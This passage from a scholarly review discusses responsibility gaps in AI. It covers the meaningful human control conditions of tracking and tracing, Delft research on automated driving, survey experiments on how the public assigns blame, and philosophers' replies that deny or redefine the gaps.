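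That criticism is not quite fair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, because their scale only has to rank reasons by how close they are to behaviour. But a reason's closeness to behaviour is not the same as its importance, and the rule gives no way to choose between two equally distant reasons, such as keeping traffic moving and giving cyclists more room.

Tracing has a similar problem. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A over patient B when the reasons do not clearly favour either. A doctor who learns only that A's age counted in A's favour still cannot explain why B was refused. She would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built in. Some theorists would have systems make no recommendation in such cases, but this would make a system much less useful if the cases are common.

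Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had partly anticipated these objections. They accepted that designing for tracking involves moral choices and that people may disagree about them. In a passage that Kozlovski quotes, they say the choice of which reasons a particular system should track "remains a normative question". This is a reasonable division of labour between philosophers and policymakers, but it means that an engineer who follows the method still needs someone with the authority to choose the reasons.

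### Putting the conditions into practice

Engineers, psychologists and philosophers at Delft worked together on automated driving from 2017 to 2021 and reported their results in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022). They applied the proximity scale for tracking and an "evaluation cascade table" for tracing to engineering cases, to find places where no suitable person could answer for a dangerous event. They required a controller to have both practical skill and theoretical knowledge, and drew consequences for driver education. At levels up to 3 on the usual 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, the person in the driver's seat may have to take over, so she needs skills that ordinary driving lessons do not teach.

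Their definition of tracking still refers to controllers' intentions, but only as far as these matter to a moral evaluation of the system's behaviour. This partly matches the view in Veluwenkamp's paper, which came out a few months later. The researchers left trials on real roads to future work.

A larger Delft group, which included Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven, looked for design requirements that would also apply outside driving. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties:

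- The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it may operate, and stays within it.
- The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of each other and of their task.
- A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

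Carmakers already specify an "operational design domain", the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral domain, which covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. People can use a hammer as a weapon, for instance, but ought not to. Kozlovski points out that such a domain could forbid a car from driving over lawns except in an emergency. It could also stop the car from judging its passenger's destination, which would deal with the gambler's case. A moral domain would not help with hard choices that fall inside it.

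The group brainstormed the properties from the two conditions and illustrated them with imagined cases of an automated car and a hiring system. This work makes the theory easier to use, but it is not evidence that systems with these properties have fewer responsibility gaps.

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025), by software researchers in Hong Kong and Tokyo, cites the four gaps as background for a method of writing requirements for human oversight. An analyst compares how a generative AI system works with the roles of the people around it, looks for responsibilities that are incomplete, ambiguous, conflicting or untraceable, and derives a requirement from each problem, recording every step in a table. In a user study, experts rated the resulting requirements higher on average than those from a standard method on six of seven measures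 of quality. Most participants were students, and nobody has tried the method on a real industrial project. The study also measured the quality of the documents, not whether the people assigned the duties could fulfil them.

Work on cars has continued at Delft with a doctoral thesis, Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

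In *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, Santoni de Sio (2024) turned towards the social conditions that affect control. The book places the loss of control and responsibility beside two other threats to freedom. Employers can use AI to dominate and exploit workers, and governments and technology companies can use it to steer political debate. After chapters on the four gaps and on meaningful human control, a separate chapter covers the social dimensions of that control. These matter for tracing because an engineer who understands a danger may still keep quiet if her employer can easily punish her for speaking up.

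### How the public assigns blame

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want responsibility to match a person's ability to control a system. Most people do not seem to judge this way, according to Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They analysed answers from 238 of the 250 licensed drivers they recruited. Each participant read about a driver called Robyn, whose car had driven itself without trouble for a long time and then suddenly asked her to take over. She did not, and the car crashed. Robyn had been paying attention in one version, while in the other four she was distracted for a shorter or longer time, either using the entertainment system or letting her mind wander.

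Participants rated Robyn's awareness, her ability to take control and everyone's responsibility on 100-point scales. They rated a distracted Robyn's awareness about 46 points lower than an attentive Robyn's, and they saw that lower awareness made her less able to take control. But they did not hold her less responsible. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower. It made no significant difference whether Robyn had chosen to look at a screen or had begun to daydream.

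Beckers and colleagues regard this as a culpability gap, because drivers get most of the blame for crashes they may have been unable to avoid. In the 2021 paper's terms it looks more like scapegoating, since a culpability gap leaves nobody to blame. The participants were not plainly wrong, however. Many argued that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have expected it to fail, much as the drunk driver is responsible because of an earlier choice. This argument is fair only if Robyn knew how badly supervising a machine would affect her attention, and research on human performance suggests that many drivers do not know this. The participants had not been told about that research, and most had never driven a partly automated car.

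*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract anonymized for review, tests the Delft conditions more directly in two online experiments. Participants read about Astra, an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, causing a preventable death. They rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

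The first experiment had 260 participants and varied the nurse's role. In one version she had to approve each decision, in another she could intervene when necessary, and in the third she had no part once the system was running. Participants' ratings were almost the same in the first two versions, although lawyers and regulators consider the difference important. Giving the nurse no part had a very large effect on ratings of her (Cohen's *d*, the difference in standard deviations, above 1.39), a medium to large effect on ratings of the IT staff and the board (above 0.73), and little effect on ratings of Astra.

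The second experiment, with 520 participants, combined these three roles with a system that either met or violated both tracking and tracing. This difference significantly changed how much responsibility participants assigned to the IT staff and the board, but not to the nurse or Astra. The abstract describes the effects as pronounced, but the partial eta squared was only 0.021 for the IT staff and 0.034 for the board. The conditions therefore accounted for roughly 2 and 3 per cent of the variation in ratings, leaving aside the variation explained by the nurse's role. Because the experiment changed tracking and tracing together, it cannot show which of them mattered.

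Participants moved blame up the hierarchy when the design was at fault, as the Delft account would recommend, but they did not excuse the nurse. On that account, someone has a better excuse when nobody properly understands the system they work with than when it is well understood. The ratings do not show that the account is wrong about her, because whether she deserves blame depends on what she knew, what she could have done and what her job fairly required, not on survey answers. Participants in Beckers and colleagues' study kept blaming a driver they considered less able to act, which is the kind of judgment the theory is supposed to correct. Public opinion still matters because, according to the abstract, people may not accept or comply with rules that assign responsibility in ways that seem arbitrary to them.

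## The replies since 2022: whether the gaps exist and how to define them

Since 2022 several philosophers have argued that responsibility gaps do not exist, do no harm or need another name. Khomkhunsorn's *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (2025) replies most directly to the 2021 paper, taking its forms of responsibility one at a time. Most of the others address the wider debate that Matthias and Sparrow began. Some quote the 2021 paper or summarise its four gaps, but they usually use "responsibility" to mean blame.

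### Whether a gap would do any harm

Peter Königs, then at the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, challenged people who worry about responsibility gaps to say exactly when a gap occurs and why it would be bad. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), he takes a gap to exist when an autonomous system does something and, because the system is autonomous, it would be unjust to blame anyone for it. Some philosophers also require that people want to hold somebody to account, but Königs treats this condition as optional.

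He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to find out what might go wrong. The vehicle injures bystanders. She is to blame because she was negligent, however autonomous the vehicle is. So a gap can arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. But then it is hard to identify anything the people involved did that would have been blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is not with an autonomous one.

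Königs quotes the 2021 paper's prediction that people who can escape blame will have less reason to prevent harm. He replies that careless people still have a reason to take care, because others may justly blame them, punish them and make them pay compensation. He also rejects Sparrow's argument about war, because an army follows the usual rules if it spares civilians, keeps unintended harm in proportion and uses the least harmful means, whether or not anyone is responsible for each death.

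This argument works better against Sparrow than against the 2021 paper, because Königs sets aside the problem of many hands. In his example, one engineer designs, builds, programs and operates the vehicle alone. The 2021 example involves three companies and several agencies, and some of the people in it act wrongly without being able to foresee the crash. Whether they were negligent depends on a standard of care that nobody has settled for such systems. Until that standard is settled, the threat of blame may not make them much more careful.

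John Danaher, of the law school in Galway, warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people want someone to punish but nobody deserves it. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argued that some gaps are worth having. He reasoned that many moral choices are tragic, meaning that two obligations conflict, neither outweighs the other, and whoever chooses is left with a sense of having failed someone. A physician who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both, faces such a choice. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, by passing it to somebody else, or by making it and living with the result. If they pass it to a machine instead, no other person has to carry the burden, but this works only if people accept that some responsibility disappears.

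Danaher claims this only for some cases, and he concedes that some machines make tragic choices worse. The burden may also pass to whoever decides whether a hospital's system should take age into account, since that person makes the physician's choice in advance for many patients. Relieving the physician may be humane, but the family of the patient who dies can still ask for reasons, and someone needs to answer them.

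### Blameless harm and indirect blame

Königs left open whether responsibility gaps exist, but Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) said in *The risks of autonomous machines* that they do not. Frank Hindriks is a philosopher at Groningen, and Herman Veluwenkamp was then in the same Delft section as Santoni de Sio. They argue that no blame is left unassigned, because some harms caused by autonomous machines are blameless and the blame for the rest belongs indirectly to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators.

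They developed the argument after Veluwenkamp had moved to Groningen. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the people who make, maintain and regulate a machine its "enablers", as opposed to operators, who take part directly in what it does. A fully self-driving car has enablers but no operator. Suppose such a car injures a pedestrian because low sun has blinded its cameras. The car itself is not to blame, because it cannot respond to moral reasons. There are then two possibilities:

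- *The enablers took proper care.* They tested the cameras in low sun and reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and the car was unlucky. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare this with a sober driver who has the sun in her eyes and crashes without being negligent or reckless. Nobody is to blame, however badly the pedestrian is hurt.
- *The engineers were negligent.* They never tested the cameras in low sun. They are then to blame for the injury, although they were nowhere near the road. The comparison is with the drunk driver, who is responsible because of an earlier choice, except that the person to blame need not be the one who directly caused the harm. Someone who sabotages another person's car may be responsible for the crash.

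Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that so many philosophers see a gap because they move too quickly from a terrible outcome to the conclusion that someone must deserve blame, or stop looking before they reach the enablers. They also think these philosophers compare machines with the wrong kind of person. Sparrow observed that a human who bombed surrendering soldiers would immediately face a war crimes charge. But a machine without moral agency is more like a small child, and people do not think that blame is missing when a small child breaks something.

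The 2024 paper also contains an argument that the concept contradicts itself. It defines a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, although it is impossible to blame any human for it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, which the definition denies.

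Much depends on the second step, which resembles the principle that "ought implies can". Philosophers have used that principle to argue that moral dilemmas are impossible. On this view, since the physician cannot save both patients, she has no duty to save both. Danaher, following Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, finds this unconvincing, because the patient she lets die still seems to have a claim on her. Anyone who agrees with him could likewise hold that a wrong can warrant blame even when nobody can fairly be blamed for it.

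The argument also applies only to definitions that require blame to be fitting, and Königs's does not. In the 2021 car crash, each person has a legitimate excuse for failing to prevent the death, so Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would presumably call the death blameless and look for blame in the smaller wrongs people committed along the way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the same situation a culpability gap. Both sides could agree about what each person deserves, so the dispute is partly verbal. The rest is about whether the excuses are good, which only the facts of a particular crash can settle.

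### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that the concern should be risk. They said that a machine has a "control gap" if it exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. Its causal control then falls short of the guidance control, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, that it should imitate.

The 2024 definition is wider and applies to any agent, including companies and people. It replaces guidance control with "moral control" to avoid depending on one theory of responsibility. Under this definition, the drunk driver has a control gap and the sober driver does not. The acceptable level of risk depends on the kind of agent. People may forgive a human weakness and still expect engineers to remove the same weakness from a machine. A self-driving car that crashes slightly less often than human drivers could therefore still have a control gap.

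In the negligent version of the self-driving car, the gap was there before the accident and would have been there if the sky had stayed cloudy. The engineers are directly to blame for leaving it open and indirectly to blame for the injury. They had what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a "duty of moral control", a duty to make sure that the car is in a position to do what it should. They list four ways to fulfil this duty:

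- turn the machine into a moral agent, which is not yet realistic for cars
- give people meaningful human control over it
- add safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage
- restrict where and how it operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

The Delft remedy remains one option among several here, but its main purpose is now to reduce danger rather than to make someone responsible.

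Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far when they say that a control gap in an artificial agent must result from a failure by its enablers. A car that keeps learning after it leaves the factory might, like Matthias's lift, become too dangerous in a way that nobody could have foreseen. It would then have a control gap, but its makers would have an excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks leave room for such a case by saying only that enablers are to blame "in principle", but then finding a control gap does not show that anyone was at fault. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the same difficulty that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raised against Simpson and Müller.

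Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, calls the existing concept "defective" and proposes two replacements. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A "control misalignment" is a fault in how control is distributed. The first concept gives new weight to a difficulty that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) had set aside. They treated the complexity and opacity of machines as obstacles to finding the guilty person, and said that philosophers had introduced the responsibility gap to describe a deeper problem.

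If investigators cannot discover whether the camera supplier or the software company should have carried out the low-sun tests, someone is to blame but nobody can say who. For the injured pedestrian, this may be no better than a case in which nobody is to blame. But better records and a competent investigator could close an epistemic gap like this one, whereas neither would help if everyone had a valid excuse.

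### Weak control and a new meaning for accountability

Khomkhunsorn, of Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, agrees that there is no culpability gap. He accepts that some harms are blameless, as when a pedestrian runs in front of an attentive driver who has no time to react. For other cases, he distinguishes strong control, which is full and direct, from weak control, which may be partial or indirect. Matthias assumed that blame requires strong control, but Khomkhunsorn argues that weak control is enough, and borrows the tracking condition to explain it. He holds that if a system under weak human control does unacceptable harm, some human must have failed.

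That conclusion holds only for systems that respond to the right reasons. Meaningful human control was a proposed remedy for the culpability gap, so even if it works, it does not show that the gap never existed. Khomkhunsorn concedes that he has solved the problem only in theory, and that in practice it may be hard to tell blameless harm from negligence.

He thinks that gaps in accountability and active responsibility remain, mainly for psychological reasons. People who work with a reliable machine come to trust it too much, stop watching it and lose their skills. They may begin to feel that the machine is in charge and that its results are not their own. To counter this, he relies on the tracing condition and on education, from primary school to professional training. He offers little evidence that education helps. In one study he cites, five groups of computer science students used a nine-step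 method for ethical decisions while designing a product. They paid more attention to transparency and responsibility, but the method did not seem to give them a lasting motivation.

Khomkhunsorn uses "accountability" in a different sense from the 2021 paper, although their conclusions about it look similar. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci meant a duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people. Khomkhunsorn starts from that definition but then says that the core of accountability lies in how a person relates to her own actions, which he calls a "sense of ownership". A person can have this sense without being able to explain her actions, and the reverse is also possible. A doctor might feel that a diagnosis is entirely her own but be unable to explain it because the system is opaque. Another might explain it well but feel that the machine made the decision. Training could help the second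 doctor, but it would not make the first one's system easier to understand. Khomkhunsorn also does not treat public accountability separately, and an official's sense of ownership cannot replace a parliament or an auditor with the power to question her.

### Responsibility with little or no control

In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand (2023), both of Delft, examine in detail whether forms of responsibility other than blame require less control. For blame, they keep the requirement of guidance control but loosen it for outcomes that several people bring about. In one example, three people who don't know about each other each pour some of a substance into a lake, and two portions are enough to poison it. Had any one of them held back, the lake would still have been poisoned, so by Fischer and Ravizza's criterion none of them is responsible. Van de Poel and Sand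 find this wrong. They suggest that it may be enough that the person's action would make a difference in some possible scenario, though they admit that this condition might be too weak.

A supplier could then share the blame for a crash even if its faulty part did not determine the outcome. This helps with the control side of the problem of many hands, but the supplier might still argue that it could not have foreseen the crash.

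Van de Poel and Sand conclude that a reasonable suspicion of control is enough to make a person accountable, which is less than blame requires. If someone slaps a friend in the middle of a conversation, the friend may rightly ask why, even if the answer is a medical condition that causes sudden movements and makes blame inappropriate. Liability, in the sense of a duty to put things right, may not require any past control. Even a person who could not control the slap should call a doctor if the friend is badly hurt.

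People can take forward-looking responsibility, which others call active responsibility, for something before they have control over it. Van de Poel and Sand mention Greta Thunberg and Nelson Mandela, who took responsibility for problems far beyond their power and then tried to gain more influence over them. Doing so is often admirable without being a duty. An engineer might likewise take responsibility for a system that nobody yet knows how to control, but the account does not establish that she has a duty to do so.

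Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. By responsibility he means answerability, and he holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she was not at fault. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death has nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an acknowledgement and an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

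If the lorry drives itself, the software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have contributed to the accident and had duties to prevent it. Kiener therefore thinks that many people are responsible, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many. He offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes but does not claim to have proved it.

This comes close to moral accountability, but it does not fill the gap the 2021 paper describes, because Kiener says an answerable person need not be able to give a detailed report. A doctor could meet his standard by telling a patient that she had taken every precaution and regretted the mistake, even if she could not say why the system had classified a tumour as harmless. Even if many people owe the patient an answer, there may be nobody who can give the explanation the patient wants.

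### Blame for a war crime in three countries

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) used an online experiment based on Sparrow's example to test how members of the public assign responsibility. They recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany and analysed the answers of 307, after removing those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or were not native speakers. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The pilot was a human called Woods in half the versions and an AI system called EMEX2 in the other half. Each participant read one version and rated the act and the responsibility of the pilot and the general on 7-point scales.

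| Country | Participants | Human pilot rated more responsible than AI pilot (Cohen's *d*) | General rated more responsible with AI pilot (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from the midpoint in Japan. They held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the versions.

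So people did not see a gap where Sparrow did. But the average held steady partly because people assigned some of the responsibility to a machine, which hardly any philosopher considers a proper target. If people blame the AI, the general may escape part of what he deserves. The experiment used a single story and asked about moral responsibility, not punishment, so it supports Danaher's retribution gap only indirectly. It also cannot show who is really to blame. Theorists of responsibility have long asked how much weight feelings such as resentment should have in deciding who is to blame, and *Responsibility gaps and technology* identifies this as one of the main points still in dispute.

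### Four gaps and one word

The arguments of Königs, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp concern blame. Even if they are right that the culpability gap is harmless or does not exist, the doctor's patient still has no explanation, and a welfare office may still be unable to get its contractor's reasons for a decision. Blaming the manager who sees no duty to prevent harm does not by itself make her company's users safer.

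The argument from incoherence could still apply to moral accountability. If people have a duty to do only what they can do, a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis has no duty to explain it, so again there seems to be no gap. Defenders of the gap could reply that she, or the hospital that bought the system, should have made sure beforehand that she could explain it. The drunk driver is responsible for the same reason. But the fault then lies in the earlier neglect, and the gap in moral accountability becomes largely a failure of active responsibility.

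This argument applies less to public accountability, because a government can usually demand a contractor's records or give an auditor the right to inspect them. The gap there is a missing institution, or an institution without a power it needs. A gap in active responsibility can exist even when the responsibility itself is complete, as when the manager has the duty but does not act on it. The duty of moral control is an active responsibility, so Veluwenkamp and Hindriks rely on active responsibility even though they deny that responsibility gaps exist.

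"Gap" can therefore mean blame without a fair target, an explanation that nobody can give, an institution that cannot do its work, or a duty that someone neglects. Veluwenkamp's replacements do not cover all of these. An epistemic responsibility gap concerns who is to blame, and a control misalignment concerns who has control. For example, a patient may know both and still not learn the reasons for her diagnosis.
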